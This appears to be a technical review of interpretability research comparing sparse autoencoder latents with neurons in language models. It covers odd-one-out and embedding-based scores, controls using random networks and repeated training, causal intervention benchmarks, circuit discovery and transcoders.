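The third passage is the intruder because the others contain units of measurement. A judge can see this without writing the phrase "units of measurement" or deciding whether days and hours count.

The marks show where the latent is active, except in the intruder, where they are on random tokens and match the average number of marks in the other passages. To cover the whole activation range, Paulo and Belrose divide it into ten parts and take all four activating passages in a trial from the same part. The latent's score is the judge's average accuracy.

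The two researchers were the human judges. They tested 105 latents from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, which is close to guessing. The judges saw only 10 to 20 trials for most latents, so a single latent's score can easily be off by 10 points or more. An earlier version of the paper, from July 2025, reported 65% overall accuracy on 56 latents.

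Language models can replace the human judges if they are good enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.83, although its accuracy was mostly lower than theirs. The small Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time. A latent that looks uninterpretable to a weak judge may therefore be clear to a better one, so the results still depend on the judge's skill even without an explainer.

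The placement of the marks may also reveal some intruders. Random marks tend to be scattered, while a latent is often active on neighboring tokens. In Chen's fuzzing data, a rule that accepted a passage whenever its marks formed one unbroken run was right 91% of the time on new GPT-2 latents. Matching the number of marks doesn't remove this clue.

### A cheaper version with embeddings

Paulo and Belrose also designed a test that needs no large language model. Like EleutherAI's embedding score, it uses a small model's vectors, or embeddings, but it compares passages with each other instead of with a description. The test takes $N$ passages that activate the latent, $N$ that don't, and one more activating passage $q$, and computes

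$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q, e_i^{+}) - \sum_i \cos(q, e_i^{-})\right)$$

where $e_i^{+}$ and $e_i^{-}$ are the embeddings of the activating and non-activating passages. If a new passage about kilograms has an average similarity of 0.7 to the other passages about measurement and 0.3 to the rest, then $\Delta$ is 0.4. The same calculation for a non-activating passage, with the two groups swapped, shows whether it belongs with its own group. Over many passages, these differences give a score that is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

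The table gives correlations with the other tests over the same 105 latents.

| | Odd one out (human) | Odd one out (model) | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out (human) | – | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Odd one out (model) | 0.75 | – | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Embedding score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

Fuzzing scores agree with the human judges' answers about as well as the model's odd-one-out scores do. This is reassuring for earlier results, because it suggests that for latents, fuzzing mostly measures something people can recognize without a description. Detection scores agree less well with the judges' answers.

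The embedding score's high correlations depend on extra training of the embedding model. Before that training, the score's correlation with human judges was only 0.42. Paulo and Belrose trained the model on about 300 latents from another SAE-like network, all of which already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The score is therefore not fully independent of descriptions, and it might favor the kinds of patterns that latents have.

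### The missing comparison with neurons

None of these text experiments included neurons. Adding them would show whether the gap EleutherAI found between latents and neurons remains when nobody has to describe the units. Since the test scores each part of the activation range separately, it could also show whether neurons are easy to interpret only when strongly active.

A neuron with more than one meaning could still get a good score. Suppose a neuron has two equally common meanings, both easy to recognize. In half of all trials, the four activating passages split two and two or all share a meaning, so the intruder is the only passage that matches no other. In the other half, they split three and one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the one activating passage that doesn't match the rest. The neuron would score 75%, above the latents' average of 64%. By the same reasoning,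 a neuron with three meanings would score 56%, and one with five would score 40%.

The experimenter would still have to decide when a neuron counts as inactive and test positive and negative activations separately. Matching firing rates would also be important. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the odd-one-out test to a model that predicts protein structures, and almost none of the frequently active latents were clearly interpretable.

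## Two checks on latents: random networks and repeated training

An SAE computes its latents from a model's activations, which carry plenty of information about the text, so a latent can track a real pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. Such a latent could still score well on interpretability tests. A hand-written function that returns 1 on the word "papers" and 0 on every other word is easy to describe perfectly, and it would do very well on detection, fuzzing and the odd-one-out test, even though it isn't part of any language model.

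A unit can therefore be interpretable even if removing it would not change the network's later computation. Conversely, the "John" neuron has a clear effect on the output but activates on texts that seem unrelated.

The direct way to test whether a network uses a unit is to intervene on the unit and see what changes. Two indirect checks need only more training runs. If high interpretability scores are evidence that latents are units of a trained network, the scores should fall when the SAE is trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If an SAE finds units that are already in the network, training a new SAE on the same network should find the same ones.

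### Latents in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the first check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialization, before any training
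- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, which have the same mean and variance as the weights in each original matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word has a different embedding each time it appears

They took 100 latents from each SAE and scored them with EleutherAI's method, mostly using fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random network's activations roughly as well as the trained network's.

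In the smallest models, latents from random networks scored noticeably lower than latents from trained ones. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The results of this check are therefore most worrying for larger models, which are the ones people want to interpret.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because a word has the same embedding every time it appears. The weights don't change between passages either, so a word such as "papers" shifts the later activations in a similar way each time, and an SAE can find that shift. One latent from an untrained Pythia-6.9B is active on "papers". A latent from another random version of the model is active on "Stark", whether the text is about Tony Stark, the city of Starkville or a company called Stark Raving Solutions.

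Some simple algebra makes the same point. Suppose an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of what is in the text and the columns of $D$ are the corresponding directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ has not, so an SAE has much the same structure to find as before. Real networks also have nonlinearities. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP produced fairly sparse outputs even from Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as pass it on, and it is unclear which effect matters more.

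Heap and colleagues accept that a random network may perform a simple computation, and that the SAE may describe it correctly. They argue only that high average scores can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned, and don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models. An earlier version of the paper had a more provocative title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

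### What did separate trained from random networks

If latents in random networks mostly detect individual words, a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent should expose them. Heap and colleagues used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, counted over the passages that activate it most strongly. The entropy is 0 for a latent that is active only on "papers" and $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, for one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens.

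Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random networks. High entropy alone doesn't indicate quality, because the control, whose latents responded to a jumble of tokens, had the highest entropy. But only the trained networks had latents with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, meaning that the latents were active on many different tokens and still fit a description.

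This is good evidence that SAEs find some learned structure in trained models. It also means that an average score mixes the latents that provide this evidence with many that a random network could have produced.

The result also affects the comparison with neurons, because EleutherAI found that latents score higher than neurons in trained models, and the same gap might exist in a random network. A neuron with random weights responds to a random direction, and random directions scored barely above chance in EleutherAI's tests. If random neurons did equally badly, latents would have a large lead even in a network that had learned nothing, and their lead in trained models would be weak evidence of how those models represent things. Heap and colleagues didn't score neurons, so this control is still missing.

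### Random networks and random SAEs

In this experiment, Heap and colleagues trained the SAE and left the language model random, whereas EleutherAI's baseline used an untrained SAE on a trained language model. The baseline's low scores show that an SAE's latents need training before people can describe them. Together, the two results suggest that training the SAE can be enough for high scores, even when the language model is untrained.

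In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on trained language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. In one version, each latent's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. These SAEs had a mean detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

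| Language model | SAE | Baseline's score | Ordinary latents' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (Gemma 2 9B) | Random, no training | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Random (Pythia-6.9B) | Fully trained | Overlaps with ordinary latents | – |
| Trained (Gemma 2 2B) | Trained, but decoder held near its random start | 0.88 | 0.90 |

(The top row gives median fuzzing scores and the bottom row mean detection scores, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

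The result in the bottom row is less damaging than it looks. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by about 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a useful direction can then reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, and its encoder is unconstrained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, so that training could change only the threshold at which a latent switches on and what it writes, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. It seems that latents can be some way off their ideal directions and keep most of their score, but only if the encoder learns something.

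Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They generated 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, made some much more common than others, and added about 20 together to make each data point. All four kinds of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If an SAE can reconstruct its input reasonably well without finding the true directions, two SAEs could both do so and find different directions.

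### Training the same SAE twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two SAEs on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random seed, and therefore in their starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE might correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, would leave A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.8.

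They ran the matching once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. The similarities form two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones, which makes the cutoff less arbitrary.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight.

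The overlap was smaller in larger SAEs and when more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. EleutherAI's Llama SAEs had about twice as many latents, so a second run might well have reproduced an even smaller share of them.

A high detection score didn't guarantee that a latent would reappear. One latent in the first Pythia SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent matched with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. But on average, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher scores. Discarding the unstable latents would probably raise the average score, so instability is unlikely to explain why latents outscored neurons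 in EleutherAI's comparison.

### Combining the two checks

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2's residual stream and measured how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the others. About half the latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth had a match in at most 5%. These results are more encouraging than the 42% from Pythia, but the test was easier because it compared only decoder directions.

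They then did the same with a random GPT-2. Descriptions of its latents could again score highly, which supports the Pythia result. But the share of stable latents fell sharply. Repeated training therefore revealed a difference between trained and random networks that description scores could miss.

Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Stable latents more often had descriptions like "the phrase 'so as to'" or "reflexive pronouns". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable latents.

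Unstable latents also had less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction and fed what remained back into GPT-2. Removing unstable latents worsened GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the unstable ones being less active. Much of what changes from run to run therefore seems relatively unimportant.

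### What changes with the size of an SAE

The latents also depend on how many the researcher chooses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any number of latents gives a *canonical* set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

The best-known reason for doubt is splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. All four latents have clear meanings, so interpretability scores can't show whether the network represents base64 as one feature or three.

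Small SAEs also miss some of the information that larger ones capture. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some of these latents mostly duplicated what the small SAE already had, but others added new information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar.

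Training rewards sparsity, which works against a large SAE learning a complete set of latents that each stand for one basic thing. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so that only "blue square" is active. The larger SAE is sparser, but its latents are less basic.

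Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first, which had 49,152 latents. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain something specific to Einstein that its list of parts leaves out. The experiment shows that many latents have internal structure, but not that they are only sums of a few simpler latents.

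### Neurons don't change between runs

A language model's neurons are fixed once training ends. Everyone who studies neuron 500 in layer 10 studies the same unit, and nobody has to choose how many neurons there are. An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, apart from a constant in some models, so no units are missing. Neurons therefore meet two of the three requirements for canonical units, at least as a description of MLP layers. They may fail the third, since a neuron with several unrelated meanings doesn't look atomic, and Leask and colleagues dismiss neurons for this reason.

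But being fixed is only a modest advantage, because the coordinates of the residual stream are fixed too, and unlike neurons they don't form a privileged basis. Neurons are part of the model's computation by construction, while we can only hypothesize that latents are, though a particular neuron might still have hardly any effect on the output.

Retraining the language model from a different random start would presumably change its neurons too, but that might reflect a real difference in how the new network works. Two SAEs with different latents are descriptions of the same network.

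### Can two different dictionaries both be right?

SAEs can describe the same activations differently without contradicting each other. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that we shouldn't treat it as a list of the features the model really uses. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

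Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific defense in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They argue that many concepts correspond to curves or surfaces in a model's activations, called manifolds, rather than single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for temperatures, ages, colors and days of the week form smooth shapes. Moving an activation gradually from the typical Wednesday activation to the typical Thursday one changes the model's predictions gradually too.

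Points on a circle are a simple example of how this could make latents unstable. Three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point perfectly, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another set that works equally well. Each latent in one set is 60 degrees from its closest counterpart in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5. If two SAEs each learned a different set, they would have no latents in common at a cutoff of 0.7.

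The defense weakens the case for individual latents. If both sets are equally valid, the network's unit is the circle, and there is no particular reason to treat any single latent in either set as a unit. Yet EleutherAI's comparison scored latents individually. Bhalla and colleagues also find that real SAEs represent these shapes rather badly, often spreading one shape over many redundant latents, and they recommend looking for groups of latents instead.

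Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens in practice. Unstable latents from different runs point in different directions but lie in similar subspaces, as if the runs used different axes for the same region. In an artificial example, they placed 80 directions freely in a 32-dimensional space and put another 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

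In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents span the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. Regions that large would overlap substantially anyway, so the similarity is less striking than in the artificial example. Many unstable latents also respond to the beginnings of words, which don't obviously lie along a smooth curve as temperatures do. Different choices of axes probably explain some of the instability, but it is hard to say how much.

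### Making latents more reproducible

The share of stable latents depends heavily on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents. But the standard SAE explained less of the variation in the activations, 83% compared with 89%.

They largely avoided this drawback by pooling latents from many runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly training the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its average description score was slightly higher (0.85 compared with 0.82). The method needed only a modest number of runs, though this still multiplies the compute used for training.

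More training data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Description scores didn't consistently improve with more data and were sometimes higher with less, so they couldn't have been used to detect that most of the latents were still changing. But more data doesn't seem to eliminate the instability, since about 8% of latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

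If the manifold account is right, it may be better to build groups of latents into the method. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) does this with blocks, each meant to capture a whole shape. Over ten training runs on the same data, single blocks almost always recovered line segments, spheres, helices and tori, but recovery of other shapes varied from run to run.

A latent that never reappears when training is repeated is a poor candidate for one of the network's own units, but even perfect reproducibility wouldn't show that the network uses a latent. The latent could reflect a regularity in the activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Reproducible directions aren't necessarily more interpretable either. Principal component analysis gives essentially the same directions every time on the same data, and in Pythia-70M those directions were no easier to interpret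 than neurons.

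## Tests of what the units cause

Suppose a model is given "The secretaries near the cars" and has to choose between "have" and "has". The correct verb is "have" because "secretaries" is plural, and the unit that carries this information might be hard to describe. A latent that is active on vehicles would do well on every test described so far, but the choice of verb doesn't depend on it.

Researchers test which units matter by changing a unit's activation while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. In ablation, they switch the unit off. Setting it to zero is a drastic change for a neuron whose activation is usually about 1.2, because its activation is rarely if ever zero when the model runs normally. Many experiments therefore use *mean ablation*, which sets the unit to its average activation and removes only the information in how the activation varies from one text to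 another.

Activation swapping gives the unit the activation it has on a different text. Let $x$ be the text "The teacher" and $m$ the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". We run the model on $x$, but give one unit the activation $a'$ that it has on "The teachers". The unit's effect is

$$m(x \mid a = a') - m(x)$$

If the swap raises $m$ from −3 to −1, the unit carries much of the information about number. Computing EleutherAI's intervention score also involves changing a latent's activation, but the score measures whether the effect is easy to describe, not how much the model relies on the latent.

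### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, part of which uses swapping to test whether a set of units holds a particular variable. One example is the carried 1 in addition. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so a person carries a 1 and gets 42. For 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. Someone who worked out 17 + 25 but used the carry from 30 + 47 would get 32.

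The benchmark does the same with a language model. The model reads "17+25=" with some of its units set to their activations on "30+47=". If the model answers 32, which is 17+25 without the carried 1, those units behaved like the carry. If it still answers 42, the swap moved too little information, and if it answers 77, the swap moved too much. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

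Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to swap:

- the whole vector
- a subset of the vector's ordinary coordinates
- a subset of its principal components
- a subset of SAE latents
- new directions, learned specifically for the variable by a method called distributed alignment search

For the three kinds of subset, they trained a mask to select which units to include. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages, averaged over layers. In the two columns on answer position, the variable is the correct answer's position among four options, not its letter. In the last two columns, the variable is a fact about a city, and the swap has to change that fact without changing others.

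| What to swap | Carry | Answer position, color questions | Answer position, science questions | City's continent | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 54 | 77 | 74 | 75 | 58 |
| Ordinary coordinates | 47 | 66 | 69 | 68 | 53 |
| SAE latents | 38 | 58 | 55 | 64 | 50 |
| Principal components | 37 | 53 | 72 | 62 | 48 |
| Whole vector | 35 | 46 | 47 | 53 | 47 |

The carry results were weak, and at chance for Gemma 2 2B, so these models may not have a carry variable. Results on the other tasks were better. Across all tasks that included latents, ordinary coordinates had the higher average score across layers in all 16 comparisons. When only each method's best layer was compared, latents scored higher three times, by one point each.

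Mueller and colleagues summarize this by saying that SAE features are not better than neurons. But they use "neuron" for a single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it. In the tasks with latents, the hidden vectors came from the residual stream, so none of the "neurons" in the table are MLP neurons. The result therefore can't show that MLP neurons are as good as latents.

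The result is still surprising for SAEs, because the residual stream's coordinates have almost no special status. Gao and colleagues had found that the best single latent predicts a property of the text much better than the best single coordinate. A mask can include many coordinates, though, and together they can carry a variable that no single coordinate represents. A set of units scores well on the benchmark if it contains the right information and little else, even if the individual units don't mean anything. Latents may also be at a disadvantage because a swap can only move information that the SAE has captured.

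The learned directions usually did best, which suggests that the coordinates aren't the ideal units either. The method for learning directions had the advantage of being given the variable to find.

### Circuits of latents

If latents are better units than neurons, a circuit that reproduces some behavior should need fewer of them.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using sentence openings whose next verb has to agree with the subject. Some were as simple as "The parents", while others put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They estimated each unit's effect on the choice of verb, kept the units whose effect was above a threshold and checked the resulting circuit with two measures.

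*Faithfulness* measures how much of the behavior the circuit produces by itself:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average preference for the correct verb, $m(C)$ is that preference after mean-ablating every unit outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is that preference after mean-ablating all units. *Completeness* uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated instead of the units outside it. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

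For example, suppose the full model favors the correct verb by 4, and ablating everything reduces this to 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model still favors the correct verb by 1 without the circuit, completeness is 0.25, which means units outside the circuit can produce part of the preference for the correct verb.

Fewer than 100 nodes, mostly latents, explained most of Pythia's behavior on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few nodes from the latent circuit eliminated the model's ability to do the task, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

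The counts are biased toward latents, because Marks and colleagues also let the circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single node, though this error is a whole vector and can hold far more information than one neuron. Without the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits worked much worse. The neurons were also a weak baseline, because "neuron" again meant a coordinate of any hidden vector, which for MLPs was the layer's output.

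In the same study, people from a machine learning community rated units for interpretability from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 53 and random neurons 33. Among units with large effects in one of the verb tasks, latents averaged 62 and neurons 30. So the latents with large effects were, if anything, easier to interpret than random ones, which was not true of the neurons.

Latents were also more useful than neurons for correcting a biased classifier. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They inspected the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on biographies balanced by gender rose from 62% to 88%. They couldn't do the same with neurons because they found essentially none interpretable.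 Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy reached only 76%.

### From MLP outputs to MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the verb experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, this time including real MLP neurons. For each type of sentence, they found the circuit using 300 pairs of examples and tested it on another 40.

MLP outputs make a bad baseline because a single neuron can affect many output coordinates. Suppose one neuron determines the choice of verb and its output vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). A circuit made of neurons needs only that neuron, while one made of output coordinates needs all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 entries, which helps explain the hundredfold difference in circuit size.

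Using neurons instead of MLP outputs removed most of the difference from SAE latents. To address the rest, Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each unit's effect.

Measuring every effect exactly would take a separate run for each unit, and Llama has hundreds of thousands of neurons at every token. Researchers therefore estimate each effect by multiplying the change in the unit's activation by the gradient, which is how much the output responds to a tiny change in that activation. The estimate can be far off when the relationship between activation and output isn't linear. Suppose the output equals a neuron's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher activation. If the activation drops from 3 to 0, the output falls by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

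*Integrated gradients*, the method in Marks and colleagues' main experiments, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. With ten points at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3, three of the gradients are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.3. Multiplying that by the change in activation, 3, gives an estimate of 0.9, which is close to the true effect. But the method needs several passes through the model, and its estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

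Arora and colleagues used RelP, a method that needs only one backward pass. For a given text, RelP treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number. Swish, for instance, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that number at its value on that text. RelP also fixes how much each token attends to the others.

A gated neuron still multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so multiplying each quantity by its gradient and adding the results would count the neuron's contribution twice. If the quantities are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but this calculation gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient.

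With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama, and circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of latents. RelP was used only to choose the neurons, and the test used the original model. The comparison also favored the SAEs, because their error terms could again join the circuit as nodes. Results for the Gemma models were similar, and it made little difference whether the SAEs had 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

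The figure of 200 is for a narrow task. The circuit only has to affect which of two verb forms is more likely, not produce English. Mean ablation keeps the other neurons at their average activation for these sentences, and attention still runs throughout.

### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic earlier studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers multi-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using a learned replacement for the model's MLP layers, it found units for Texas, the intermediate step. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind.

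For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next tokens. Using Transluce's automatic descriptions, they picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups. Two neurons were about Dallas and two about Texas. The others were about capitals, states, saying the name of a capital, or saying "Austin".

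They then tested the groups by multiplying the activations of each group's neurons by a constant between −4 and 4. Every group except the one for the concept of a state could change the model's top answer, and the changes in these five groups made sense. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could make the model's top answer the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions, a surprisingly large effect. The neuron's description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

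This is good evidence that some neurons have understandable causal roles and that researchers can find them without an SAE. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers selected 23 of the 257 neurons for having meaningful descriptions, and their account leaves out the other 234. They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and were always active. This is reasonable for studying what is special about the Dallas question, but those neurons still contribute to the answer.

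### A small circuit can be hard to read

A circuit of 200 neurons and a circuit of 200 latents are equally sparse, but one could still be much easier to understand. Polysemantic neurons can form small circuits, because a narrow task may involve only one of a neuron's meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to plural nouns and to chemical formulas behaves like a pure plural neuron on sentences about secretaries and cars. It is easier to interpret on that task, but the label "plural" doesn't cover its response to chemical formulas in other text.

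Some of the neurons in the verb circuits look mixed. One neuron in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Arora and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the neurons in their circuits, so we can't say whether MLP neurons would close the gap in Marks and colleagues' ratings.

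Automatic descriptions can also miss what a neuron does. When Llama answers addition questions, one neuron in layer 21 contributes to the answer almost only when the answer ends in 1. Its contribution separates those questions from the others nearly perfectly (0.999, where 0.5 is chance), but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron tracks answers that end in 7, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents. A search through these descriptions would have missed both neurons' clear roles in arithmetic.

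The number of connections is another obstacle. When Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections between them, they had to leave roughly 100,000 connections in place to keep faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways of grouping them.

### What attribution can miss

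Attribution methods usually estimate each unit's effect separately, so they can miss units that substitute for each other. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to make the model choose "have". Ablating only one doesn't change the answer, so each neuron seems unimportant, even though ablating both does change it.

Exact measurements don't solve this. In another part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues scored methods for finding circuits by how far the circuits' behavior was from the full model's, with 0 as the ideal. On one task with the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, ranking connections by their exact individual effects scored 0.49, while the best approximate method scored 0.01. They suggest that part of the reason may be that they used fewer examples for the exact method, which takes more compute. They also suggest that individual effects can poorly predict what happens when many connections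 change together.

RelP also holds attention fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing which earlier word the model attends to. The near-perfect scores on verb agreement show that this mattered little there, but it could matter more on a task that depends more on where the model attends.

Faithfulness and completeness catch some of these mistakes because they test the whole circuit in the original model. For example, a missing backup neuron would result in poor completeness. But these tests can't rule out that a quite different set of neurons would have done equally well.

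### Do transcoders change the comparison?

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes what the layer has written, but not how the layer computed it. A *transcoder* is a similar network that replaces the MLP. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimize

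$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ is its list of latents. Only the target differs from a standard SAE's, which is its own input.

Transcoders make connections between layers easier to study. An SAE latent is usually a mixture of many neurons, so tracing its cause through an MLP means following all of them and their nonlinearities. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of two fixed vectors. The dot product is the same for every text, so it describes the model in general. Dunefsky and colleagues could tell from the weights alone that one latent in GPT-2 small responds mainly to the ends of Polish surnames, such as "kowski".

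But this mostly solves a problem that SAE latents created. A neuron's input and output vectors are fixed too, so one can compare them in the same way. A gated neuron has two input vectors to compare instead of one.

Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents. They did not test neurons. Transcoders may be better than SAEs at finding the units that an MLP uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this in a model built so that its MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The closest transcoder vectors were about 53% more similar to the true ones than the closest SAE vectors.

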